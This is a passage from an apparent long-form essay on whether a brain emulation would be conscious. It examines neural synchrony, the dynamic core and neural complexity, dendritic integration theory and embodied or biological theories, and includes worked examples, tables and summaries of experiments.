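Distant areas may be hard to synchronise at gamma frequencies because signals take too much of the short cycle to travel between them. If long-distance beta synchrony is what matters, an emulation's spike timing can be less precise, since timing errors of 5 milliseconds leave 82% of the phase locking at 20 Hz. But the experiment doesn't show that beta synchrony produces awareness. The masks also degraded the images, and the patients could do the task only when they saw the words, so either difference might account for some of the synchrony.

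In 2003, Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer considered synchronised firing sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that it helps one coalition of neurons win its competition with others. On that view, an emulation could do without synchrony if it had some other way of deciding the competition.

Other researchers still give synchrony a larger role. *Lateral Information Processing by Spiking Neurons* calls gamma synchrony "the best marker of consciousness" and proposes that consciousness accompanies zones of synchronised neurons that move through the cortex. Electrical junctions between neurons hold these zones together, so an emulation would need the junctions or a good substitute. Moyal and Edelman more cautiously link visual awareness to fast rhythms nested inside slower ones, where each slow cycle of 8 to 12 Hz may mark off a packet of information carried by gamma activity. Their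 proposal would still require fairly accurate timing, but the evidence they review mostly shows a correlation between such rhythms and awareness. The Cogitate experiment has since failed to find the lasting synchrony in visual areas that integrated information theory predicted.

### The dynamic core

Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi began with two features of experience. Each experience is unified, since people see a whole scene rather than separate colours and shapes, and each differs from an enormous number of others that the person might have had. In 1998 they proposed that the brain process behind consciousness must have both features. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* summarises their hypothesis:

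- A group of neurons contributes directly to experience only if it belongs to a cluster that becomes highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds.
- The cluster must also be highly differentiated, which means that it selects each pattern of activity from a very large repertoire in less than a second.

They called this cluster the dynamic core. Its members interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain, and they can change from moment to moment. Two-way connections between areas of the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, hold the core together. Edelman called the continuous exchange of signals along these connections "reentry".

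The dynamic core hypothesis explains why synchrony alone is not enough for consciousness. During a seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together, so the brain is highly integrated, but its repertoire of activity patterns is small. The cerebellum has too little integration. It has four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but Sarasso and colleagues describe it as a collection of largely independent modules, and damage to it doesn't seem to affect consciousness. On this theory, a modeller could represent the cerebellum, and therefore most of the brain's neurons, quite coarsely without removing experience, although the emulation's movements might be clumsy.

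Timing errors matter much less over a window of hundreds of milliseconds than over a 40 Hz cycle. If the core depends on how many spikes each group of neurons fires in successive 200-millisecond windows, random errors of 10 milliseconds would move only about 4% of spikes into a different window. The same errors would destroy almost all locking at 40 Hz.

Fine timing could still matter indirectly, because whether a cell fires at all can depend on whether its inputs arrive together, as with neuron C in the first section. Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011), in *Biology of consciousness*, also expect reentry to produce synchronous patterns that link distant areas. They cite a study of binocular rivalry in which each image flickered at its own frequency. Magnetic recordings from distant parts of the head became more coherent at the frequency of whichever image the person was seeing. But they describe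 synchrony as helping to integrate the core, which they suggest switches between groups of neurons about ten times per second. At that rate, timing errors of 10 milliseconds leave 82% of the locking.

### Neural complexity in four units

Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already devised a way to measure integration and differentiation together, called neural complexity, in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). It is based on entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a system's state. A unit that is on half the time and off the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. The integration of a group, I, is the sum of its units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. It is zero if the units are independent and grows as they constrain one another.

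For a system X with N units, neural complexity compares the integration of the whole with that of its parts. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* gives the formula in this form:

C = the sum, for k from 1 to N, of [(k/N) × I(X) − average I of all groups of k units]

Complexity is high when small groups are nearly independent but the system as a whole is not.

Consider three systems of four units, where each unit is on half the time. In the first system, the units are independent. In the second, they all switch on and off together. In the third, units 1 and 2 are independent, unit 3 is on when exactly one of those two is on, and unit 4 copies unit 1.

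| System | Entropy of the whole | I(X) | Average I of pairs | Average I of threes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All together | 1 bit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mixed | 2 bits | 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.83 |

For the mixed system, single units add 0.5 − 0, pairs add 1 − 0.17, groups of three add 1.5 − 1, and the whole adds 2 − 2. The total is 1.83 bits.

The mixed system scores highest, but only slightly higher than the synchronised one, because four units allow little differentiation. With eight units, complete synchrony scores 3.5 and a suitable mixture scores 7.8. The gap becomes much larger in bigger systems, because the score for complete synchrony grows in proportion to the number of units, while the highest possible score grows roughly with the square of that number.

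Even four units have some neural complexity, so the small-network objection applies here too. But Edelman and colleagues write that no measure of integration can by itself account for the mechanisms of experience, and that such an account must also explain how conscious states can be about something. Neural complexity also makes units driven by the same outside source look integrated, even if they never affect one another. Tononi later replaced it with a causal measure, which became the basis of integrated information theory.

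The formula also doesn't specify what a unit is. It could be a neuron that fires or stays silent for one millisecond, or a brain region averaged over a second, and the choice changes the score. Sarasso and colleagues suggest using experience as a guide. A moment of experience seems to last tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Electrical stimulation of the human visual cortex can produce flashes of different colours when it activates a volume about the size of a minicolumn, a narrow column of roughly 100 neurons, but the differences in colour disappear when it activates a much larger column. Sarasso and colleagues therefore propose minicolumns, measured over hundreds of milliseconds, as a reasonable starting point.

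The stimulation results are the closest thing here to direct evidence about detail, but forcing a large column to fire all at once is different from describing its normal activity with an average. We also don't know whether stimulating single neurons would reveal still finer differences.

### Large spiking models

Edelman's group tested their ideas in increasingly large simulations. In 1997 Erik Lumer, Edelman and Tononi simulated two visual areas and the connected parts of the thalamus with 65,000 spiking neurons. Given visual input, the model produced brief episodes of synchronous firing at 20 to 60 Hz, although nobody had programmed the rhythm. Loops within the cortex could sustain the rhythm by themselves, and loops through the thalamus amplified it.

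Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, went much further, simulating one million multicompartment neurons of 22 types and almost half a billion synapses. The long-distance connections came from a scan of a human brain, and much of the rest came from studies of cats and rats. Each synapse changed depending on which of the two cells it connected fired first. Simulating one second of activity took a minute on 60 processors.

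Izhikevich and Edelman's simulated network at first always fell silent within seconds. They then added random neurotransmitter release at the synapses for 30 minutes of simulated time while the synapses adjusted, and afterward the network stayed active without any input or noise. The learning rule had favoured patterns in which neurons fire at fixed delays from one another rather than simultaneously. So even if consciousness doesn't depend on exact timing, an emulation that learns this way needs spikes in roughly the right order.

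Different areas also developed different rhythms. Every area had the same local circuitry, so the differences probably came from the long-distance wiring. Gamma rhythms of 40 to 50 Hz were strong locally but out of step from place to place, so they largely cancelled out when averaged over a centimetre of cortex. A model that used one average for a patch that size would leave them out.

Some properties of single cells also affect the dynamic core. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, cortical neurons tend to fall silent after they receive input, partly because potassium currents become stronger. Sarasso and colleagues report that these silent periods break up the chains of interaction between areas, and that complexity then collapses. *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005) uses thousands of simulated neurons with several such currents to model the change from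 waking to sleep. An emulation with the correct wiring might therefore never wake up if its neurons fell silent too easily. One adjustable current per neuron might be enough to prevent this.

### One extra spike

Izhikevich and Edelman ran their million-neuron model twice from the same starting point, but gave one neuron in the frontal cortex an extra spike in the second run. The extra spike caused some neurons to fire and others to miss a spike, and the changes eventually reached every neuron in the network. On average, the two runs differed by one standard deviation in overall electrical activity after 400 milliseconds. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no clear difference.

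They offered two interpretations. Single spikes may be too unpredictable to matter, so that only the statistics of firing do, or every spike may help determine what the brain does next. Both could be true, because a single spike could affect which thought someone has half a second later without affecting whether they are conscious or what kinds of thoughts they tend to have.

Real brains seem to be similarly sensitive. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the part of a living rat's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. To compute reliably despite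 this noise, the cortex would have to rely on firing rates or on large, sudden voltage changes from many inputs arriving at once. Such voltage changes were very rare in the recordings, so the researchers concluded that the cortex probably relies on firing rates.

This is strong evidence against demanding an exact replay, since even a perfect copy of a brain would soon produce different spikes from the original if a single synapse behaved differently. It is weaker evidence that timing carries no information. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a network whose output neurons follow a deterministic rule, yet their spike times look random and change from trial to trial. Irregular spikes therefore aren't necessarily noise. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* notes that rodents can detect the stimulation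 of a single cortical neuron. That took a rapid train of spikes, though, rather than just one.

Statistical features of spike timing can also matter. *Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion* distinguishes exact spike sequences that repeat whenever the same situation recurs from average features, such as the proportion of spikes that are synchronous. In its recordings from monkeys, the irregularity of a neuron's firing often carried information that its spike count did not. An emulation could reproduce such features without repeating any particular sequence.

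Synchrony theories need only this second kind of accuracy. Neurons for "red" must fire together with neurons for "square", but it doesn't matter which of the many neurons for red fire on a given cycle. An emulation is therefore accurate enough for these theories if its phase locking and its proportion of synchronous spikes fall within the range the original brain would show over many runs.

### Could regional oscillators be enough?

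A model doesn't need spikes to represent synchrony. It can describe each region by its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle, and let connected regions pull each other's phases together. Take two regions with natural frequencies of 40 and 42 Hz. Their phases obey

dθ₁/dt = 2π × 40 + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = 2π × 42 + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the phases of the two regions, and K is the strength of the connection. If K is below 6.3 per second, the faster region keeps pulling ahead. If K is 12.6 per second, both settle at 41 Hz, with the faster region about 2 milliseconds ahead. Two numbers, one phase for each region, can therefore represent timing to the millisecond.

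Networks of such oscillators can also have varied activity. Moyal and Edelman describe work by Murray Shanahan on networks divided into densely connected clusters with a few links between them. Some clusters synchronise while others do not, and the groupings keep changing. They also describe a regional model based on the wiring of the human brain, in which waves of activity form recognisable patterns that last for a while and then quickly give way to others. This is at least the kind of behaviour the dynamic core hypothesis requires.

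A model with one phase per region still can't use synchrony to show which features belong together. If a single oscillator represents the whole colour area, it can't put "red" in step with "square" and "blue" in step with "circle" at the same time. The model needs separate oscillators for different features in different parts of the scene. An average also hides which neurons take part in a rhythm. The main excitatory cells in Izhikevich and Edelman's model fired only two or three times per second, so a cell that followed a 40 Hz rhythm would fire on about one cycle in 16. If content depends on which cells fire on each cycle, the model has to represent individual cells or very small groups.

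The dynamic core hypothesis might allow somewhat coarser units. The Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness* summarizes Tononi's view as attributing consciousness to interactions between groups of neurons rather than to brain cells as such. If those groups are minicolumns, a model could replace each one with a few averaged variables and still satisfy the theory, as long as the averages interact as the real columns do. But the human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, or about 160 million minicolumns, which is more than two million times the number of units in Luppi and colleagues' 68-region model of the cortex.

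## Would an emulation without dendrites lose experience?

The theories discussed so far mostly don't require an emulation to reproduce the shape of neurons. Dendritic theories are an exception, because they link consciousness to an interaction between two parts of the same cell, and a point neuron has only one part. If the interaction matters because of its effect on the cell's firing, a second voltage in each relevant neuron would probably be an adequate substitute. That substitute might fail if processes inside living cells are part of experience itself, but there is little evidence that they are.

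### How two inputs produce a burst

The theories focus on the layer 5 pyramidal neuron, the main output cell of the cortex. Its basal dendrites, which surround the cell body, mostly receive input from the senses and lower cortical areas. A long apical dendrite rises to layer 1, at the surface of the cortex, and branches into a tuft. The tuft mostly receives context, in the form of feedback from higher areas and signals from "non-specific" parts of the thalamus, which don't relay sensory information.

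The tuft is so far from the cell body that its signals almost completely fade before reaching it. In *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999) found how these signals can still affect the cell's firing. They recorded from several points along single neurons in slices of rat cortex. In one neuron, they injected a current of 0.3 nanoamperes into the apical dendrite, which raised the voltage at the cell body by only 1.4 millivolts. They then made the cell body fire once, and the spike travelled back up the dendrite without causing another spike. But when they injected the same current into the dendrite 5 milliseconds after stimulating the cell body, the dendrite produced a calcium spike, a broad pulse that depends on calcium channels, and the cell body fired a burst.

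Without the earlier spike, this dendrite needed 1.2 nanoamperes to produce a calcium spike. Across all 27 neurons tested, a spike at the cell body roughly halved the current needed. The resulting bursts had two or three spikes at about 100 per second. The effect was strongest at a delay of 5 milliseconds. At delays of 10 to 130 milliseconds, the earlier spike made a calcium spike slightly harder to trigger.

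*The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes* (Ledergerber and Larkum, 2012) repeated the measurement in three layers. The earlier spike lowered the threshold by 41% in layer 5 neurons, which also had a wider time window than neurons in layers 2/3 and 6. Larkum describes the window as about 30 milliseconds in *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations*. An emulation could therefore usually tolerate timing errors of a few milliseconds, but not when the dendritic input is only just strong enough to reach the threshold.

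Inhibition can prevent the burst without silencing the cell. A single spike from one inhibitory neuron changed the dendrite's voltage by only about 0.75 millivolts, but it blocked the calcium spike and left the ordinary spike intact. Stronger inhibition could block calcium spikes even when it arrived up to 400 milliseconds earlier.

### From bursts to consciousness

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed dendritic integration theory in 2020. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020), in *Dendritic Integration Theory*, describe layer 5 pyramidal neurons as the point where two loops meet, one linking areas of the cortex with each other and the other linking the cortex with the non-specific thalamus. When the apical dendrite can influence the cell body, the neuron sends the thalamus a signal that combines data with context. The thalamus then sends signals back to apical dendrites across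 the cortex. When the apical dendrite and cell body are uncoupled, the cortex can still process sensory data, but unconsciously.

The theory uses the same mechanism to explain whether someone is conscious at all and what they are conscious of. It doesn't give any cortical area a special role, but it requires a thalamus or something equivalent, so an emulation of the cortex alone would not be conscious however detailed its dendrites were.

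David LaBerge and Ray Kasevich proposed an earlier dendritic theory in 2007. They identified the neural basis of consciousness with raised activity in apical dendrites, within circuits that link the cortex and thalamus.

Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021) defend a related view called apical amplification. They argue that the brain computes the contents of perception unconsciously, and that those contents become conscious when apical input amplifies them enough. The apical input doesn't change what the neuron represents. For example, if a neuron responds to vertical edges, signals about danger or a current goal can make it respond more strongly, but its spikes still indicate a vertical edge. Unlike dendritic integration theory, this view requires only that the two inputs be active together, not that their content match.

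These theories make different kinds of claim, and only some of the claims are about what consciousness is.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What an emulation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coinciding inputs make a pyramidal neuron burst | How a cell works | The same response, if bursts matter to consciousness |
| Apical amplification makes perceptual contents conscious | How brains produce conscious perception | Something that amplifies the right signals |
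| Conscious perception requires coupled neurons in a loop with the thalamus | A necessary condition, based on mammals | The coupling and the loop |
| Consciousness is raised activity in apical dendrites | What consciousness is | The activity itself, which a program might only simulate |

Most recent statements are closer to the second and third claims than to the fourth. In *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, Suzuki and Aru (2025) call certain receptors in the apical dendrites "the switch of consciousness", but a switch can control a process without being part of it. They also suggest that dendritic coupling could control ignition in global workspace theory and feedback in recurrent processing theory, which would make dendrites only supporting detail for those theories.

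### Evidence from touch, anaesthesia and sleep

In 2016 Naoya Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to lick when they felt a slight movement of a whisker. They measured calcium activity in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. When the same movement, near the threshold of detection, was repeated across trials, this activity predicted whether the mouse would detect it. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* reports that bursts at the cell body also distinguished trials on which mice licked, including false alarms, from trials on which they didn't.

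Takahashi and colleagues then found that suppressing dendritic activity made the mice less likely to detect a movement, and that increasing it with light made them more likely to. The light also made them lick when nothing had touched the whisker. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* suggests that the mice felt an illusory touch, and calls this interpretation "bold but highly plausible". But the light could instead have made them more ready to lick without giving them any experience. A follow-up study in 2020 found that the link between dendritic activity and detection was largely confined to layer 5 neurons that send signals out of the cortex, which fits the theory's emphasis on the thalamus.

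The experiments are good evidence that apical activity affects detection, but they don't show that Larkum's coincidence mechanism is responsible. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* describes an earlier experiment in which feedback arrived too late to coincide with the sensory signal, so calcium spikes might depend on some other combination of inputs.

Evidence from anaesthesia links apical dendrites to the state of consciousness. In a 2009 study that Bachmann and colleagues describe, Masanori Murayama and Larkum blew puffs of air at rats' hindlimbs. The dendrites responded four times as strongly when the rats were awake and still as when they were anaesthetised, and 14 times as strongly when the rats moved the limb in response. Bachmann and colleagues propose that the larger increase could reflect conscious perception, but the movement might also have sent extra signals to the dendrites.

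Suzuki and Larkum (2020) tested the coupling more directly. They used light to activate the tips of the apical dendrites and recorded electrical activity between there and the cell body. In awake animals, this quickly made the cell bodies fire at a high rate. Under each of three anaesthetics (isoflurane, urethane and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine), the signal faded along the dendrite and caused few spikes or none. Sensory input that arrives near the cell body can still make these neurons fire under anaesthesia, so the uncoupling could explain why anaesthetics disrupt feedback more than incoming sensory signals.

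In awake animals, blocking certain receptors for glutamate or acetylcholine also uncoupled the dendrites, as did inactivating a nucleus in the non-specific thalamus. Blocking noradrenaline receptors did not. These results help explain how uncoupling happens, but they also show that uncoupling some dendrites doesn't make an animal unconscious. Dendritic integration theory can accommodate this if the rest of the cortex was still coupled. A stronger test would uncouple these dendrites throughout the cortex and leave everything else unchanged, which no anaesthetic does.

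More evidence points to layer 5. *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports that several anaesthetics made these neurons, but not other types of cortical cell, fire in synchrony across large distances in mice. The synchrony changed as the animals lost and regained consciousness. Suzuki and Aru report that activity in the apical dendrites became out of sync with activity in their cell bodies at the same time. Something similar happens in sleep, when activity in the apical dendrites follows brain waves called spindles but activity in the cell bodies does not.

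Suzuki and Aru also acknowledge evidence that the cortex may not be essential to every kind of consciousness. Cats and rats without a cortex behave much like intact animals, and patients remain conscious after surgeons remove large parts of it. If these animals have experiences, pyramidal neurons can't be necessary for all experience, but they might still be necessary for the detailed perception the theory was designed to explain.

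### What a point neuron leaves out

Larkum reduces the mechanism to three rules. The neuron fires once if basal input crosses one threshold and fires three times if apical input crosses a higher one. A spike at the cell body temporarily halves the apical threshold. If the basal threshold is 1 and the apical threshold is 2.2, brief inputs have these effects:

| Basal input | Apical input | Spikes |
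|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |

A point neuron that adds up its inputs can't produce this pattern, whatever weight it gives each input. The apical input alone causes no spikes, so it must add less to the total than a basal input of 1.2, which causes one. The apical input and the basal input of 1.2 together must then add less than a basal input of 2.4. But together they cause three spikes, while the basal input of 2.4 causes only one, so a smaller total would have to produce more spikes than a larger one.

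Real pyramidal neurons are more complicated than this. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict when a detailed simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it to the millisecond. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors let dendritic branches produce their own spikes, so most of the complexity apparently came from interactions on the branches.

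This is strong evidence that one point neuron is a poor copy of one pyramidal neuron. But the artificial networks predicted the firing without having branches, so the result isn't evidence that a conscious emulation needs them.

### Two compartments or two neurons?

A model can keep the coincidence rule without the whole dendritic tree. *Action potential initiation in a two-compartment model of pyramidal neuron* (Yi, 2017) divides the cell into a part around the cell body and an apical part that can produce calcium spikes, using five variables for the whole neuron. If 80% of the human cortex's 16 billion neurons are pyramidal cells, giving each one a second voltage would add about 13 billion voltages to the 86 billion in the Fudan simulation. That is a 15% increase, although each added voltage would also need a few other variables.

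*A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* tests a model of this type on Takahashi's task. The model's layer 5 neurons each have a somatic compartment (the cell body) and an apical one. Input from the thalamus lets spikes travel from the cell body to the apical compartment and trigger calcium activity there, which makes the cell body fire a burst of spikes. The model reproduced the main signs of detection that Takahashi and colleagues had found in mice. Because it covers only one perceptual task, it supports the claim that two compartments are enough for the mechanism, but not the claim that they are enough for experience.

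The type of compartment matters more than the number. The dendrites in the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex are passive, so they can't produce calcium spikes, however many compartments they have. Under dendritic integration theory, a network of active two-compartment neurons would be a better candidate for consciousness, even though it would need much less computation.

Two point neurons can also follow Larkum's rules for the inputs in the table. The first fires once when basal input exceeds 1. The second receives the apical input, plus 1.1 whenever the first fires, and sends two spikes to the first neuron's targets if its total input exceeds 2.2. In the four rows, the second neuron's totals are 1.1, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.6. It fires only in the last row, so the pair sends 1, 1, 0 and 3 spikes, as the pyramidal neuron does. Inhibiting only the second neuron prevents the burst but leaves the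 single spike.

In a computer program, a two-compartment neuron and a pair of point neurons are both sets of variables that affect one another. This seems to weaken the objection that dendritic integration theory requires the two streams to combine inside one cell. Current flows continuously between compartments, while point neurons exchange spikes, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter to experience if the effects on the rest of the network are the same.

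A regional model would have more trouble, because data and context have to reach the same cell. Suppose in a group of 100 neurons, basal input makes half of them fire 10 times per second, and apical input doubles a neuron's rate if it is already firing. If the apical input reaches the same half, the group averages 10 spikes per second. If it reaches the other half, the group averages 5. A model that records only the average basal input and the average apical input would give the same result in both cases. It would have to divide the group into smaller groups whose neurons receive similar inputs.

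A two-compartment model also leaves out where on the tuft each input arrives. That may be acceptable on the apical amplification view, because Marvan and colleagues say the neuron sums all its apical inputs into a single value, from which the separate inputs can't be recovered. But the branches help determine that value, so a modeller might need to represent some of them to calculate it correctly. Simulating learning could also require more detail, since Ledergerber and Larkum note that the timing rules for changing synapses in layer 5 match the time window for dendritic spikes.

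### Could processes inside the cell be part of experience?

Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, note that AI programs may capture the interactions between neurons but don't simulate the processes within them. Leaving those processes out is reasonable if consciousness depends only on the interactions, but they write that "we do not know whether that assumption is correct". They compare consciousness to cellular respiration, which needs real molecules. They claim only that the relevant description might be far more complex than current theories suggest, not that consciousness requires respiration or that software could never capture it.

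One argument that an emulation without dendrites might lose experience comes from anaesthesia, which removes consciousness even though the brain's wiring stays the same and early sensory areas can respond almost normally. Something more specific than wiring must have changed, and the best-documented change is inside pyramidal neurons. Aru and colleagues add that artificial neural networks usually leave out the type of receptor that controls this change.

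But the change inside the cell also changes how the cell affects other cells. In Suzuki and Larkum's experiment, uncoupling the dendrite stopped its input from causing spikes. In Takahashi's experiment, detection was correlated with bursts at the cell body as well as calcium activity in the dendrite. These results are consistent with the inside of the cell being part of experience, but they are equally consistent with it mattering only because it determines the cell's output. An experiment to distinguish the two would have to change the dendritic process while keeping every neuron's spikes the same.

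Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) describe a thought experiment that comes close to this. Researchers record every spike in someone's brain during a conscious experience, then play the same spikes back into the same neurons. Suppose they could replay the spikes without the dendrites causing any of them. If the person had the experience again, the pattern of spikes would be enough by itself. If not, either the processes inside the cells matter or the neurons have to cause one another's spikes, as they do in a normal brain but not in a replay. A negative result therefore wouldn't show that dendrites are constitutive of experience. Nobody can carry out the experiment at present.

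There is some reason to think a substitute would work. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* notes that calcium spikes compensate for the length of the apical dendrite, and that pyramidal neurons with shorter apical dendrites have weaker calcium spikes, which trigger only a single spike at the cell body. If the brain uses calcium spikes to get a signal across a long cell, a program that can send the signal directly may not need them. Marvan and colleagues also say that amplification can occur through more than one process inside the cell, which fits a theory about what amplification achieves better than one about a particular molecule.

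Leaving out the coincidence rule should also affect behaviour. *Cellular psychology*, by Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues, connects these neurons with attention, working memory and the use of context to interpret ambiguous images. An emulation made of ordinary point neurons might therefore fail some of Linssen and Koene's tests. The modeller could then add a second compartment or extra neurons until it passed. If it then matched the original brain's activity and behaviour, the remaining reason to doubt that it had experience would be the possibility that Aru and colleagues leave open.

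## Does a conscious emulation need a living body?

Neurons exchange signals, but they also keep themselves alive, and the brain helps keep the whole body alive. Embodied and biological theories hold that consciousness arises from these life-sustaining processes. The weaker versions require a brain that predicts and regulates a body, and a simulated body might be enough for that. The strongest versions require actual metabolism, which a program on an ordinary computer lacks, however detailed it is. Studies of people whose brains have lost much of their connection to their bodies suggest that bodily signals affect emotion more than whether someone is conscious. But these people all have living brains, so the studies don't test whether consciousness requires metabolism.

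### Feelings as predictions about the body

Interoception is the perception of the body's internal state, such as its heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth applies predictive processing to interoception. The brain guesses the body's internal state much as it guesses where a cup is, but mainly to control that state, so a prediction can serve as a target. If the brain predicts normal blood pressure and the pressure is too low, it can remove the error by raising the pressure.

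Seth thinks emotions and visual experiences feel so different because they depend on different kinds of prediction. The brain's visual predictions are about what is there, so people see objects in space, while its predictions about the body concern how well the body is doing, so emotions feel good or bad. He also suggests, more tentatively, that all experience may rest on a formless feeling of being alive.

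Antonio Damasio treats feelings as signals of success or failure in surviving and flourishing, according to Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Bud Craig traced feelings to maps of the body in the insula, a fold of the cortex. In 2013, Damasio and his colleagues described a patient who still had a wide range of feelings after a disease had destroyed the insula on both sides of his brain, so feelings probably don't depend on that area alone.

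If predictions about the body are enough for consciousness, an emulation needs the brain areas that make them, including the brainstem, and something to send those areas signals, so emulating the cortex alone would not be enough. The simulated body could be quite crude, because the brain receives only signals from the heart. A few equations that produced a realistic pulse and blood pressure might be enough. The brain areas that receive the signals would need more detail, since an emulation that averaged their activity too heavily couldn't distinguish hunger from nausea.

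### When people lose contact with their bodies

Bodily signals seem to influence perception. In 2014 Hyeong-Dong Park, Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues showed people a pattern so faint that they only sometimes saw it. The brain's response to the heartbeats just before the pattern appeared helped predict whether they would see it, and neither changes in the heart's activity nor the general excitability of the cortex explained this. The result is a correlation at the threshold of vision, so it doesn't show that people need signals from the heart to see.

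Evidence from spinal injuries is mixed. In 1966 George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with injured spinal cords, who said that they felt less fear and anger than before, especially if the injury was high in the cord. His method was weak because it relied on memories of how emotions had felt years earlier. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and her colleagues found that people with such injuries still reported intense emotions, including some that were stronger than before. Even a high injury leaves much of interoception intact, because the vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord.

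In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control blood pressure, heart rate and sweating degenerate, so the body no longer reacts normally to emotion. Hugo Critchley's group found that these patients' emotional feelings were slightly blunted. But in a 2004 study by Heims and colleagues, such patients had no major problems recognising emotions, understanding other people or making decisions in a gambling task.

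People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, and many can move only their eyes. In a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 such patients described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. An emulation therefore shouldn't need to move a body to have experiences, at least if it copies a brain that once moved one.

None of these conditions cuts off the body completely. The blood still carries hormones, sugar and carbon dioxide to the brain, which still responds to them. The evidence therefore counts against theories that require movement or any single channel of bodily feedback, but it barely counts against the view that experience requires a body of some kind to regulate.

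### A simulated need for blood sugar

Some theorists think predictions about the body are not enough, because feelings exist to tell a creature whether its needs are being met. Mark Solms argued in 2021 that a creature with several needs has to feel them to decide which is most urgent when its reflexes don't settle the matter. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the robots would have something to protect. Solms thinks an artificial system could have feelings. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that Seth disagrees with him about whether predictive processing would make such a system conscious.

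A simple controller shows what it would take for a program to have a need. Let G be the level of sugar in a simulated body's blood, in millimoles per litre, with a target of 5. Each minute the body burns 0.1 and a simulated liver releases an amount u:

new G = G − 0.1 + u

u = 0.1 + 0.2(5 − G)

If exercise lowers G to 3, the liver releases 0.5 in the first minute, which raises G to 3.4. Over the next three minutes, G rises to 3.72, 3.98 and 4.18.

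This controller reads G directly, which no brain can do. To make it infer G instead, we can give it an expected level of 5, with a variance of 1, and a noisy sensor reading of 3.5, with a variance of 0.5. The reading is twice as precise as the expectation, so the best estimate is (5 + 2 × 3.5)/3 = 4, and the liver releases 0.3. The program now does a very simple version of what Seth describes, but it would run just as well if G fell to 1. With different numbers, the same equations could control the temperature of a room.

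A modeller could add consequences in several ways.

| Version | What happens if the level stays too low | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The program only tracks G | Nothing else changes | Nothing |
| G limits how much the emulation's neurons can fire | The emulation becomes confused, then stops functioning | The emulation's mental life |
| The computer is in a robot, and G is the charge of its battery | The hardware shuts down | The machine's operation |
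| The machine also has to make its own parts and energy supply | The machine decays | The machine's existence |

The second version is the most interesting for emulation because it could still be entirely software. Low blood sugar confuses people and can make them lose consciousness, so a faithful emulation might need this link anyway. G would then affect everything the emulation thought and did, including its ability to find simulated food. If having a need means depending on something to keep functioning, the emulation would have one. Solms's version would also require competing needs, such as warmth and air. These would add only a few variables, because a whole-brain emulation of a human would already include the circuits that choose between needs.

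Critics can reply that the number matters only because of a rule a programmer wrote. The computer keeps working whether or not the emulation starves. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a data centre uses energy to run a simulation but has no intrinsic interest in the algorithm's survival. That seems true of the hardware, but the hardware may not be what matters, since the atoms in a person's body have no interest in that person's survival either. The emulation's defender can say that the need belongs to the emulation, the pattern that would break down, and not to the computer.

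Another objection is that software has less to lose than a living thing. In *AIs are not people* (2026), Taylor Belrose stresses that software can be copied and reset, whereas living things can't "restore from backup". A backup would make an emulation's death less final, but it wouldn't obviously make starvation less unpleasant. A person who knew that doctors could revive them would presumably still find suffocation terrifying.

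### Theories that require real metabolism

A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory produces cars and a computer produces outputs, but neither produces itself. The philosopher Evan Thompson sees autopoiesis as the root of mind, because things in the surroundings can be good or bad for a system that must keep producing itself. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Thomas Fuchs holds that the feeling of being alive comes from the self-regulation of the whole organism and can't be a model that the brain computes. On these views, even the second version of the controller only represents a need without having one.

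Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. This differs from biopsychism, according to which all living things are conscious. He considers versions of different strengths, which have different implications for an emulation:

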